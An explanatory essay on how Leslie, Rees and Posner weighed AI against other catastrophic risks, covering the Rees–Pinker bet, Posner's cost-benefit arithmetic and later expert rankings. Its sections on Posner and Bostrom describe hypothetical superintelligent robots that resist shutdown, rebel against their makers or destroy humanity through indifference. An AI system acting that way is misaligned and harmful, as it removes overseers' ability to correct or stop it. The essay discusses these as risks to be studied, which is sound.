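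Rees (2021) recalls in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with his opponent, that he fervently hoped to lose the bet. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted it in 2017 for $400, with the winnings to go to charity. Pinker had written two books on the historical decline of violence, poverty and disease, and he had several reasons for expecting to win. He thought that people overestimate the probability of anything they can vividly imagine, and that they see pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as naive. Past incidents had also been small. The Rajneeshee cult had poisoned 751 people without killing any, the anthrax letters had killed five, and a leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory had killed 66. Pinker held that when an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it.

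Pinker's other main argument was that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still also have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a virus. He added that complex plots tend to fail through accidents, incompetence, defections and surveillance. He was in effect claiming that p in the calculation above is far smaller than one in a million. Rees replied that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world, and that rare, extreme events account for most of the total risk. Pinker accepted part of this, agreeing that catastrophic pandemics are unlikely but not astronomically so.

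Pinker's argument from the small number of plotters is better than his argument from the past. Few people could have engineered a virus before 2017, so the record of attacks up to then is weak evidence of what would happen once many people could. The same problem arises with superintelligent machines, which have never killed anyone because nobody has built one. But the shortage of competent plotters limits only deliberate attacks, not bioerror, in which competent, well-meaning researchers have an accident.

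Covid-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. Matt Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. Rees had excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted the bet otherwise, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed by e-mail that they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and put off the decision.

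In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Ridley reviewed the list shortly before the deadline and found that none was likely to do so. Most had taken no position, he thought it unrealistic to expect such a statement from China's agency, and Public Health England no longer existed. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), used the same test and resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

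The bet depended on what health agencies would announce, so Pinker could have won even if the virus did come from a laboratory. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) agreed that his win left the scientific question open. He explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, whereas a scientist should keep considering all the relevant evidence. He told Ridley that he was uncertain but would put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Rees, who lost the bet, also thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin. But when Ridley had earlier congratulated Rees on winning, Rees replied that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China.

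A proven leak would be a bioerror on the scale Rees predicted, but the people responsible would be professional scientists at a well-known institute, not the lone weirdo he feared. The bet had no bearing on his view of AI, because neither its terms nor his argument for it mentioned machines.

### What the fifty-fifty estimate covers

Rees wrote that the chance of "our present civilisation on earth" surviving to the end of the century was "no better than 50-50". Tickell quoted the sentence in his review and doubted it because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense. The estimate is an upper limit, and it concerns the survival of a civilisation rather than the human species.

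The publisher's description of Rees, by contrast, applies the figure to humanity. In the news report on Brothers Judd, Rees calculates that the odds of an "apocalyptic disaster" had risen from 20 per cent a hundred years earlier. The subtitles encouraged the confusion. Tickell's review is printed with the subtitle "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", and Campbell (2003), in *Our Final Century*, reviewed the book under the subtitle "Will the human race survive the twenty-first century?" A reader who saw only the cover would reasonably have concluded that Rees was giving the odds of extinction.

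Rees several times corrected the impression that he had expected humanity to wipe itself out. In a lecture printed in the New Statesman (2014), he recalled that he had expected setbacks but not extinction, and said his publisher had deleted the question mark from the title. The announcement article, published two weeks before the book, still includes the question mark. Campbell remembered this a little differently, from a radio discussion in which Rees agreed that perhaps he should have added one. Rees joked that the American title, *Our Final Hour*, was chosen because Americans seek instant gratification.

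The book also warns of something worse than the fall of a civilisation, but gives no probability for it. Rees wrote that twenty-first-century technology, through malice or misadventure, could jeopardise life's potential, "foreclosing its human and post-human future". South China Morning Post's *Scientists* quotes this warning directly after the fifty-fifty sentence. It is close to what Bostrom had called an existential risk the year before. Anyone who cites Rees for a 50 per cent chance of existential catastrophe is applying his estimate for the fall of civilisation to this separate warning.

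Rees's 50 per cent estimate covers every cause together, from nuclear war to engineered viruses. He did not say how much each contributed, so the estimate does not show how likely he thought a disaster caused by AI was. He told Vision that he had in mind a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. A violent takeover by machines on that scale would therefore count, but a peaceful transition to a world run by superintelligent machines would not, even though it might end our "present civilisation".

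### Could anyone hold the research back?

Rees titled one chapter "Slowing science down?", and his short argument for the wager shows why he doubted that regulation would work. Even if every nation regulated dangerous technologies, he wrote, the chance of enforcing the rules seemed to him as small as with the drug laws. The comparison fits his main fear, that a single offender could cause a catastrophe. Drug laws reduce the supply of drugs without ending it, and stopping most offenders would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

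Rees and Pinker expanded on the argument in their 2021 article. A nuclear weapon requires elaborate, conspicuous, special-purpose equipment, whereas biotechnology is small in scale, has many innocent uses and even attracts hobbyists. In 1975 the leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on which recombinant DNA experiments to rule out. Four decades later, researchers were spread across more countries and under more commercial pressure, so the precedent was less encouraging than it looked. After two groups showed in 2011 how to make the H5N1 influenza virus more transmissible, the American government stopped funding such work in 2014, then relaxed the ban in 2017. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could make smallpox too.

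This reasoning counts against the proposal in Joy's essay to give up the most dangerous lines of research altogether. Rees shared Joy's fear that knowledge alone would soon be enough to cause a disaster. But if they were right, a ban would be very hard to enforce, because a government can't easily tell who has kept the knowledge and is using it. Scientists who cheat, possibly the more dangerous group, would carry on after the others had stopped.

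Partial restraint could still be worth having, so weak enforcement is a better argument against relying on a ban than against having any rules. In the illustration above, cutting the number of capable people from a million to 1,000 reduces the yearly risk from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, even though the law still can't reach those 1,000. Rees and Pinker both saw a case for tighter security and independent monitoring at laboratories that handle lethal pathogens.

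Rees was defending a prediction about biology when he made his bet, and he did not apply the argument to AI, though his phrase "potentially dangerous technologies" is broad enough to include it. The argument would apply well to AI if a lone programmer could build a superintelligent machine, since computers are at least as common as laboratories and have even more innocent uses. If building one took a large organisation with a lot of equipment, the project would be more like building a nuclear weapon, and governments would have a better chance of finding and stopping it.

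## How did Posner treat superintelligent robots in Catastrophe?

Posner classed a disaster involving intelligent robots as a scientific accident, along with disasters involving particle accelerators and nanotechnology. His opening chapter, *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?*, begins with natural catastrophes and divides man-made ones into scientific accidents, other unintended catastrophes and intentional ones. In Posner's scheme nobody has to want the robot disaster, whereas Leslie's enthusiasts for replacement did.

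The classification also suggests a remedy. In extracts on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web page *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, Posner says that technology causes the risks in this class and that slowing it down "may therefore be the right response". Slowing technology would be the wrong response to asteroids, since only technology could find one and push it aside.

### From human-level robots to extinction

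Put in order, the extracts make an argument with five steps.

1. Robots with human intelligence may exist some day, perhaps soon, by which Posner means "decades, not centuries".
2. They would go on to exceed human intelligence. Posner thinks Kurzweil is "probably correct" that a computer which reaches our level will "necessarily roar past it".
3. Such robots might have as little use and regard for us as we have for other primates, which would make us "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees".
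4. A robot does not have to be conscious to be destructive.
5. Unless people program the robots carefully, they might destroy indiscriminately and turn on their creators.

Posner hedges nearly all of this with "may", "perhaps", "probably" or "might". His second step doesn't require Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines redesign themselves. Robots could overtake us because engineers kept improving them, and there is no obvious reason why progress should stop at the human level, which matters only to humans. But "roar" implies that this would happen quickly, which needs a further argument. If each improvement took years, people would have time to notice the danger and respond.

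The fourth step is a reply to the common objection that a computer cannot really want anything, since a virus can kill without wanting anything. This is compatible with Leslie's worry about unconscious successors. Together the two positions are rather bleak, because a machine with no inner life could destroy us and then have nothing worthwhile of its own.

The last step depends on what Posner means by "carefully programmed." His sentence could refer to a program without mistakes or to one whose goals take account of human survival. A program without mistakes would not be enough, because a robot could run flawless code in pursuit of the wrong goal.

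### Indifference and rebellion

The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that robots could harm us out of indifference while pursuing something else. People don't hate chimpanzees, but they clear forests for farmland, and the animals that lived there die. One weakness of the comparison is that we, unlike chimpanzees, would design the beings that threaten us and could try to make them care about us. That attempt might fail if the programming were careless.

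Robots with no use for us might leave us alone, so Posner also needs a reason why they would take something we need. Instrumental convergence is one such reason, because energy, land and materials are useful for almost any task. MIRI presents this as the view of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and contrasts it with Posner's. With this premise, indifference is a serious danger, since it requires no hostility and could arise from many different goals.

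MIRI finds another mechanism in Posner, in which machines that become self-aware reconsider what they were built to do and refuse to go on being "bossed around by a dumber species". This rebellion requires more assumptions. A machine that re-evaluates its goals must judge them by some standard, and if that standard comes from the same goals, the machine will probably approve them. It might have acquired a different standard, but that would not necessarily make it hostile. People resent taking orders from someone less clever partly because they are social animals with a rank to defend. A robot would feel this resentment only if its designers or its training had instilled it.

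Posner can include a rebellion by self-aware robots without contradicting himself, because his claim that an unconscious robot could be destructive does not imply that a conscious one would be safe. More plausibly, a robot might ignore an order because obeying would interfere with its task, as in Good's remark about the off switch. This would look like a rebellion to the owner, though the robot would not be acting out of injured pride.

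Indifference and rebellion also call for different precautions. If the danger is indifference, choosing the right goals for the robots beforehand might be enough. But if robots can rebel by discarding the goals their designers chose, careful programming will not keep us safe for long, and people would have to either control the robots permanently or not build them. Posner's condition about careful programming therefore fits indifference better than rebellion.

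Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile libertarian review, quotes Posner's suggestion that the robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", perhaps with mind control as in the film *The Matrix*. The last two outcomes don't suit robots that have no use for us, because zookeepers and slave-owners have a use for their captives. The film may have influenced him, since the review says it had become his favourite.

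### Four risks without the robots

Posner dropped the robots before his main analysis. In *The Big One*, a long review for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Parson (2007) reports that Posner quickly dismissed most of the dangers on his list. Some, such as earthquakes and volcanoes, were too small to count. Others, including omnivorous nanomachines and superintelligent machines, would need decades of scientific advance to become real threats. That left asteroids, an accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism, one from each of his four categories.

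According to Mises Daily, the same four risks receive the most attention, especially on public policy. Bailey (2005), in *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, describes a March 2005 talk in Washington in which Posner also discussed these four.

Posner's reason for the selection is less certain. He wrote "decades, not centuries" to suggest that intelligent robots might come soon, whereas Parson says Posner set them aside because they were decades away. Both could be right if Posner wanted to analyse only dangers that already existed. But "dismisses" is a strong word for how he treated machines he thought might be a few decades away, and Mises Daily says the prospect of them disturbed him.

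Posner also does not seem to have chosen risks consistently by how soon they might occur. He claims on page 117 that "primitive nanotech assemblers have been built". The blogger Peter McCluskey, who was disappointed that the book gave AI so little attention, thought the claim was false and could not find what Posner was referring to. If Posner believed it, he can hardly have thought nanotechnology was very remote, yet he left out nanotechnology too. He kept abrupt climate change, although Parson suggests that a realistic calculation would place the catastrophe a few decades in the future.

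A likelier explanation, though only a guess, is that the four risks were easier to quantify. Astronomers could count asteroids, physicists had published estimates for the accelerator, and the government had a budget for defence against bioterrorism. There was much less information of this kind about robots. Posner also knew that warnings could backfire, and Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, quotes his observation that "after enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention". Because he wanted governments to take asteroids seriously, he had some reason not to list robots beside them.

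Posner's proposals for AI were mostly general. He suggested slowing technology and implied that careful programming would help. Mises Daily lists a remedy for each of the four main risks but none specifically for robots. For scientific accidents, the remedy is to have a federal agency weigh the costs and benefits of each project. Posner put AI in that class, so the agency could presumably review AI projects too.

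The proposal suits accelerators better than robots. The Department of Energy owns RHIC, the collider on Long Island, and Posner admitted that private firms would have little incentive to build such a machine. Many firms, however, would want to build intelligent robots. Mises Daily asks what should happen if Bill Gates wanted to build a private accelerator, and treats the question as science fiction. The same question about AI would have been practical, because a review of government projects could miss a robot built in a private laboratory.

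### What an accelerator accident would cost

Posner's method resembles a rule from negligence law that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under Hand's rule, a person who causes an injury is liable if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Posner made a similar comparison for risks that could end the world.

He considered the accident in which a lump of quark matter, called a "strangelet", converts the earth into more quark matter, leaving a dense sphere about 100 metres across. The strangelet would have to be stable and negatively charged, and physicists think both conditions are very unlikely. Teams at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, set upper limits on the probability, based partly on the moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays.

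Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. As Parson explains, he doubled the world population of 6 billion to allow for people who would never be born, then multiplied by $50,000 a life. The doubling gives all future generations together only as much weight as the people alive at the time. The $50,000 is also low, since economists usually infer a value of several million dollars a life from what people in rich countries will pay to avoid small risks. Posner reduced that value about a hundredfold when the probability of death was below one in a million.

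Posner put the probability of the accident at 1 in 10 million a year. This makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the collider's ten-year life after discounting at 3 per cent. He assumed the research was worth $250 million a year, so its total value would exceed the collider's costs by $400 million. Subtracting the expected loss left minus $100 million, so the collider failed the test.

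The result is sensitive to the inputs. Parson gives the expected loss for the first two rows below, and the other two use the same formula.

| Annual probability | Value of a life | Expected loss over ten years | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Posner's figure) | $50,000 | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN team's limit) | $50,000 | $10 million | +$390 million |
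| 1 in 10 million | $2 million | $20 billion | −$20 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 (Brookhaven team's revised limit) | $2 million | $400 billion | −$400 billion |

The last row uses $2 million a life because Posner returned to a more conventional value for probabilities above one in a million. The row's probability is twenty times Posner's own figure, but its expected loss is 800 times as large.

Because of this sudden jump, Posner's figures treat an asteroid that kills a quarter of humanity as five times worse than one that kills everyone. He valued the damage from a two-kilometre asteroid, which would kill 1.5 billion people, at $3 quadrillion, but used $600 trillion for a ten-kilometre asteroid that killed everyone. Parson calls the reduced value of life Posner's strangest proposal, but points out that it does little to weaken the conclusions. Posner used it only to estimate minimum losses for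 the two least likely risks, and a higher value would strengthen the case for precautions.

When Posner had no probability for a disaster, he divided what the government spent on preventing it by the loss it would cause. The result is roughly the probability at which the spending would be justified. For a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans, he divided $2 billion a year by $1 quadrillion and got 1 in 500,000. He thought the true probability was much higher, though he did not say how much higher, and concluded that the United States was spending too little.

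### The same calculation for robots

Posner's method requires a probability that superintelligent robots will exterminate humanity, but he does not seem to have offered one. Bostrom notes that Posner gave no number even for the overall risk of extinction, which he called only "significant". Suppose, using numbers invented here for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the robots will exterminate humanity thirty years from now.

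If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, the expected loss is $600 billion. Discounting at 3 per cent for thirty years reduces this to $247 billion, about 500 times the loss that counted against the collider. Because the chance is above one in a million, Posner would have valued each life at $2 million under his own rule, which raises the expected loss to about $10 trillion.

A longer delay does not change the conclusion much. With the lower value of life, the expected loss is $137 billion if the disaster is fifty years away and $31 billion if it is a hundred years away. The loss would fall to the collider's $500 million only if the disaster were about 240 years away. If the disaster stays thirty years away, the two losses would be equal only if its probability were as low as 1 in 500,000. Posner expected intelligent robots within decades, so by his own arithmetic their distance in time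 did not justify leaving them out.

There may still have been a reason to wait, because an expected loss justifies spending only to the extent that the spending reduces the risk. Parson shows this with a formula in which *E* is the amount spent, *L* is the loss and *P* is the probability that remains. If *P* = *kE*^(−*a*), where *k* and *a* are constants, then the best level of spending satisfies *E*/*L* = *aP*. Here *a* measures how well the spending works. When *a* is 1, Posner's backwards calculation gives the right answer. When *a* is close to zero, almost any spending is a waste, however large the loss.

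Early work on AI could well have had a low *a*. Researchers in 2004 did not know what kind of machine they would have to make safe, so some of their precautions might have been useless for the machines that engineers eventually built. But *a* would have had to be very low to justify little spending. Even if *a* is 0.01, so that spending 1 per cent more reduces the risk by only 0.01 per cent, the formula justifies spending about $2.5 billion in present value if the remaining risk is 1 in 1,000.

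Posner used another argument for waiting when he discussed gradual global warming. According to Bailey, he reasoned that better technology in 50 or 60 years might solve the problem more cheaply. That argument is weaker for robots, since better technology is also what makes them dangerous. Waiting would help only if knowledge of how to control the machines grew at least as fast as their abilities.

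Slowing AI research would also cost far more than closing a collider. Intelligent machines might produce enormous wealth, whereas Posner suspected that the collider's true benefits were close to zero. Removing the illustrative risk completely would be worth at most the $247 billion, and the benefits lost by a long delay could exceed that. Posner partly answered this with what he called a modest version of the precautionary principle. He thought that people in rich countries gain little welfare from becoming richer still, so more wealth is unlikely to justify an increase in catastrophic risk. The argument is weaker for poor countries and for benefits such as curing disease.

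The most serious difficulty is that the probability is invented. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff asks how we can know that we are doing too little about these dangers if we don't know how big they are. The question is especially hard to answer for robots, because there is no evidence like the moon's long exposure to cosmic rays to limit the risk estimate. But Posner also had no well-founded probability for a catastrophic biological attack, and he kept bioterrorism in the analysis, so not knowing the odds doesn't justify leaving out robots alone.

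Fischhoff also gives a reason not to ignore small risks, which is that they add up. About one car journey in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in 100 dies in traffic. Posner wanted governments to consider the combined risk of many improbable disasters, and an estimate of that risk will be too low if it leaves out superintelligent robots.

### Parson's criticism of the method

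Parson agreed with Posner that these dangers were real and that governments should do more about them. But he complained that the common method contributed little to the argument, because Posner developed it "thinly" and applied it "unevenly". For instance, Posner sketched several alternatives to ordinary discounting but did not use them. He also did not make clear when he was relying on his modest precautionary principle.

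Posner's treatment is most uneven on climate change and bioterrorism. He counted a permanent 20 per cent fall in economic output as a climate catastrophe, although civilisation could survive it. He then recommended a tax on emissions without using the available estimates of what cutting them would cost. On bioterrorism, he abandoned the framework when weighing security against civil liberties, and relied on his belief that defenders of those liberties exaggerate the harm of restricting them.

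Posner also made an arithmetic mistake. Parson noticed that the book gives the implied annual probability of a climate catastrophe as 1 in 388,000 when it should be about 1 in 39,000. Posner was still using the wrong figure in his Washington talk, where Bailey reports that he calculated it by dividing spending of $1.7 billion by a loss of $66.6 trillion. The error makes existing spending look ten times less adequate than it was.

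Bailey also objected that Posner counted too little of what society already spends. Intelligence work, medical research and better communications all offer some protection against a biological attack. Bailey guessed that the total would be enough for an annual probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Anyone who tried the backwards calculation on AI would also have to decide which spending counts, since research on reliable software might help to control a robot even if nobody funded it for that purpose.

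Posner did not claim much precision, which partly answers these criticisms. Parson concedes that Posner used the backwards calculation only to compare numbers that differed by many times, where a rough rule may be good enough. Stone adds that Posner meant his policies as hypothetical proposals for discussion, not for immediate action. These points excuse the rough figures, but they do not explain why he used the method for some decisions and abandoned it for others. The year after Parson's review, Posner (2008) returned to the subject in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, using the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami as an example of a disaster with a very low or unknown probability and enormous losses.

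Parson doubted that even a better cost-benefit analysis would settle every case. He thought the method suited asteroids and climate change, where the main question is how to buy safety at a reasonable price. With accelerators, the only way to reduce the risk is to restrict the research, so people have to decide how much they are willing to risk for knowledge. Posner's suggestion of slowing technology would require a similar decision about AI. People would first have to agree on whether they want a world with superintelligent robots, and putting a price on each outcome would not make them agree.

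### Near-gods and early hominids

Posner was not impressed by the prospect of converting humans into "more or less immortal near-gods", which he said the law professor David Friedman had described as the upside of rapid scientific advance. Friedman took a much more expansive view of the future. In a draft of his book *Future Imperfect*, Friedman (2002) recalls his shock at the conservatism of a cabinet member who warned that, perhaps a century from now, someone would turn the key in his car and find that the world had run out of petrol.

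Posner replied that this was a doubtful benefit, and certainly smaller than the loss from extinction. He added that such a change might itself count as "a form of extinction", since a person and a near-god are so different. He argued that we think of early hominids as having died out, not as having become us.

The comparison with early hominids is weaker than it looks, because they changed over many thousands of generations and no individual lived to see the result. Friedman's near-gods would be living people who had changed, perhaps gradually, and who might remember their earlier lives. They could reasonably say that they had survived. Posner's argument works better for the species, since a biologist might well classify such creatures as a new one, but it is not obvious that this reclassification would harm anybody.

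His answer also fits awkwardly with his own method. The $600 trillion is a price for deaths, based ultimately on what people will pay to avoid the risk of dying. Many people would pay a great deal to become immortal, so by that measure the conversion would be a benefit, at least for those who chose it. Posner would need another way of valuing outcomes to count it as a loss. He said only that it "could be thought" a form of extinction, so he may not have wanted to count it as a loss.

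Rees had treated the post-human future as a reason to keep humanity going, but Posner thought reaching it might be one of the ways humanity ends.

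## How much weight did AI receive beside the other dangers?

AI was a minor topic in all three books. Leslie's lists of risks have 27 entries, and only one concerns computers. Rees gave asteroids their own chapter but didn't give machines one, and Posner left robots out of his main analysis. None of the three seems to have given AI a probability, and the overall estimates that people quote from Leslie and Rees cover all causes combined.

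### Space, dates and remedies

The comparison below relies on chapter lists, library records, reviewers' descriptions, and articles by Leslie, Rees and Posner. It doesn't include page counts for AI, so it is a better guide to where AI stood in each book than to how much space it received.

| | Leslie | Rees | Posner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 310 pages, seven chapters | 228 pages, twelve chapters | 322 pages, four chapters |
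| Space for AI | One of 27 listed risks; perhaps three pages (estimate) | No chapter of its own; pages not counted | Part of the opening survey of risks; pages not counted |
| Heaviest treatment | The doomsday argument | Biological terror and error | Asteroids, accelerators, climate change, bioterrorism |
| Probability for AI | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Expected date | Perhaps the twenty-first century | None reported; doubted the boldest forecasts | "Decades, not centuries" |
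| Mechanism | Faulty weapons control, system breakdown, deliberate replacement | An innocent error or a malevolent person | Indifferent or rebellious robots |
| Remedy | None reported for computers | None reported for machines | Slower technology, careful programming |

The estimate for Leslie assumes that his seven chapters are equally long, so the two on dangers would fill about 90 pages, or a little over three for each of the 27 dangers. Nuclear war probably got more than that, since Quill and Quire's reviewer found detailed, up-to-date information in the book on false alarms in military detection systems. The reviewer also complained that the doomsday argument took up too much of the book. Leslie spent most of two chapters defending it, nearly as much space as he gave to all the dangers together.

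The notes in Rees's book begin on page 189, so his chapters average roughly 13 pages, counting the prologue and epilogue. Rees named two dangers in his chapter titles, asteroid impacts and "terror and error". Asteroids were hardly his main worry, since in his New Statesman lecture he called it reassuring that the yearly risk from them is not growing and is the same for us as it was for the Neanderthals. Whether a danger has its own chapter is therefore a weak sign of its importance in Rees's book. Asteroid impacts may have one because they are easier to separate from other topics than a new technology is.

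Readers of Posner disagree about how much he wrote on AI. According to MIRI, he discussed it "at some length". But McCluskey, who reviewed the book in January 2005, was disappointed that Posner "gave little attention to the risks of AI". MIRI was probably judging by what could be expected of a federal judge in 2004, when even a few pages on superintelligent robots were a lot, while McCluskey was judging by the size of the danger. He otherwise praised the book's summary of the risks as thorough and unbiased, and he thought Posner worried too much about the loss of biodiversity, so he wanted different priorities more than a longer book.

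### What reviewers noticed

Leslie's discussion of the dangers of computers made little impression on reviewers in 1996. Bracewell, a retired professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, was better placed than most reviewers to comment. In his Times Higher Education review, he copied "Disasters connected with computers" along with the rest of the list but did not discuss it further, and told readers to concentrate on population growth instead. John Allemang, in Quill and Quire, mentioned supernovas, nanotechnology and particle accelerators but not AI.

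Jon Turney, who reviewed Rees for The Independent, mentioned super-intelligent robots once and then spent much of the review on fanatics and viruses. He considered engineered viruses "closer to reality than the other nasties" Rees speculates about. The reviewer in Universe Today's *Book Review* took Rees's subject to be well-intentioned or malicious scientists who push the boundaries of nature, and found this a strange message from a prominent scientist.

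By 2004 reviewers had noticed Posner's robots, but mostly treated them as a curiosity. In *Risky Business*, a review for Slate, Rosen (2004) ended a list of examples from the book with Posner's sentence about robots that might put us in zoos. Mises Daily quoted the same sentence. It may have got so much attention only because it is the most quotable thing Posner wrote about AI. Rosen, a law professor, found "a peculiar unreality" in the whole book, not just the robots, and thought Posner had missed the real threats, which were "psychological and political".

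Fischhoff, in Issues in Science and Technology, agreed with Posner that the later *Matrix* films had weak plots, but never mentioned intelligent machines as a danger. Parson mentioned them only to report that Posner had dismissed them. McCluskey was the only one of these reviewers who wanted more about AI. About six reviews can't establish what the public thought, but they suggest that critics were unlikely to fault an author for giving AI only a few pages.

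### How specialists ranked the same dangers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave machines a much higher place. He made a list of "bangs", meaning relatively sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. He tried to put them in rough order of probability:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
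4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered biological agent
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. physics disasters
9. naturally occurring disease
10. an asteroid or comet impact
11. runaway global warming

Bostrom ranked risks by how likely he thought they were to end intelligent life. He put superintelligence above all four that Posner analysed, which came fifth, eighth, tenth and eleventh, and directly above an engineered virus, Rees's greatest fear. Leslie's list isn't in order of probability, so it can't be compared with Bostrom's item by item. But Leslie included volcanic eruptions and nearby supernovas, while Bostrom excluded supervolcanoes and supernovas as too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster.

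The order is only a rough guide, which Bostrom offered as a basis for discussion and not as a firm claim. He also conceded that some people might find the simulation entry frivolous, and anyone who does will have less confidence in a ranking that places it just below nuclear war. His definition of a bang raises another difficulty. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Humanity would end, but the machine would itself be intelligent and would have originated on earth, so strictly speaking this isn't a bang unless the machine also stops existing or doesn't count as intelligent life. Bostrom presumably meant the ranking to cover human extinction.

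Bostrom's entry on superintelligence is only about 90 words long. He gave physics disasters more than twice as many words, even though he ranked them four places lower and thought the known examples seemed impossible under the best current theories. A writer can consider a danger serious and still have little to say about it, so a short passage in Leslie, Rees or Posner doesn't prove that its author thought the risk was small. Bostrom still explained in his short entry how a machine could kill everyone without malice. He described the error as mistaking a subgoal for a "supergoal", or treating a means as the ultimate end.

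The first separate estimates came after all three books. In July 2008, participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
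| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

AI and nanotechnology weapons tie for the highest median estimate of extinction risk, at 5 per cent each. The AI figure is about a quarter of the 19 per cent for all causes, but this share is only rough because medians of separate answers don't have to add up.

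AI is also the only cause with the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. Respondents seem to have thought that a machine able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median drops from 10 per cent for a billion deaths to 1 per cent for extinction. How badly Rees underrated AI, if he did, therefore depends on the threshold. His fifty-fifty estimate was about the survival of civilisation, which is closer to the billion-death threshold than to extinction. At that threshold, respondents thought an engineered pandemic twice as likely as an AI disaster, so Rees's order of priorities was much like theirs. This defence doesn't apply to Leslie, because his subject was human extinction.

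The survey is less useful for judging Posner because the organisers did not ask about asteroids, climate change or physics experiments, three of his four main risks. Some respondents added these when invited to name other dangers, but the survey has no medians for them.

The numbers also have serious limits. The survey was informal, the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophic risk, and the published summary doesn't give their number. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, but some people may have meant them as zero, in which case the medians are too high. They also warned about biases, including the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, and unpacking bias, in which people judge a danger more probable when someone spells out its separate forms. The survey also isn't independent of the 2002 list, because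 Bostrom wrote the list and co-wrote the survey report, and many participants had presumably read his work.

Later estimates put even more weight on AI. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that there was a one in ten chance of unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of reducing such risks, quotes his total for all causes as one in six. AI therefore made up about 60 per cent of his total. The comparison with 2008 is inexact because Ord counted the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

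### Why did AI get so little?

Bostrom suggested three reasons why scholars had done so little work on existential risk in general. The gravest dangers came from future technologies that people had only recently begun to understand, the subject was speculative and crossed many disciplines, and people disliked thinking about something so depressing. Dislike of the subject can't explain the place of AI in these books, because writers who discussed a vacuum collapse that would tear the galaxy apart were presumably willing to think about depressing subjects.

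Distance in time explains fairly well why Rees gave AI less weight than other dangers. He was writing about one century, and Turney's remark that engineered viruses were closer to reality matches his priorities. In 2015 Rees noted that some people thought the best-known AI scenarios "too futuristic to be worth worrying about", and said the disagreement was basically about timescale. Parson gave the same reason for Posner, but it fits less well because Posner expected the robots within decades.

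The nearness of the danger doesn't explain how much space Leslie gave AI. He was considering the next 500 years and thought computers were a nearer danger than grey goo, so he would have given them a good deal of space if he had allocated it by nearness.

Lack of data is a weaker explanation. Nobody had data on the collapse of the vacuum or on grey goo either, and Leslie discussed both. Posner even thought people ignored catastrophic risks because, as Fischhoff quotes him, without a historical record "it is difficult for people to take [events] seriously". Posner did need numbers for his cost-benefit analysis, but Rosen reports that he admitted his accelerator figures were "arbitrary". He could have used an arbitrary probability for robots, as he did for strangelets.

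McCluskey attributed Posner's treatment of AI to his expertise, guessing that a specialist in law and economics could do little about "more of an engineering problem" that better laws were unlikely to solve. The guess is reasonable but doesn't explain Posner's selection of dangers. He also wrote at length about deflecting asteroids, which is an engineering problem, and about whether colliders are safe, which is a physics problem.

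McCluskey's review also contains an argument against his own guess. He criticised Posner for ignoring the bias that leads scientists to dismiss concerns about harm from their research. AI researchers could have the same bias, and it is a problem of incentives, which law and economics studies. McCluskey might have disagreed, but better incentives could help even before anybody knows how to build a safe machine. They could make researchers look for a way to do it, or slow them down until they found one.

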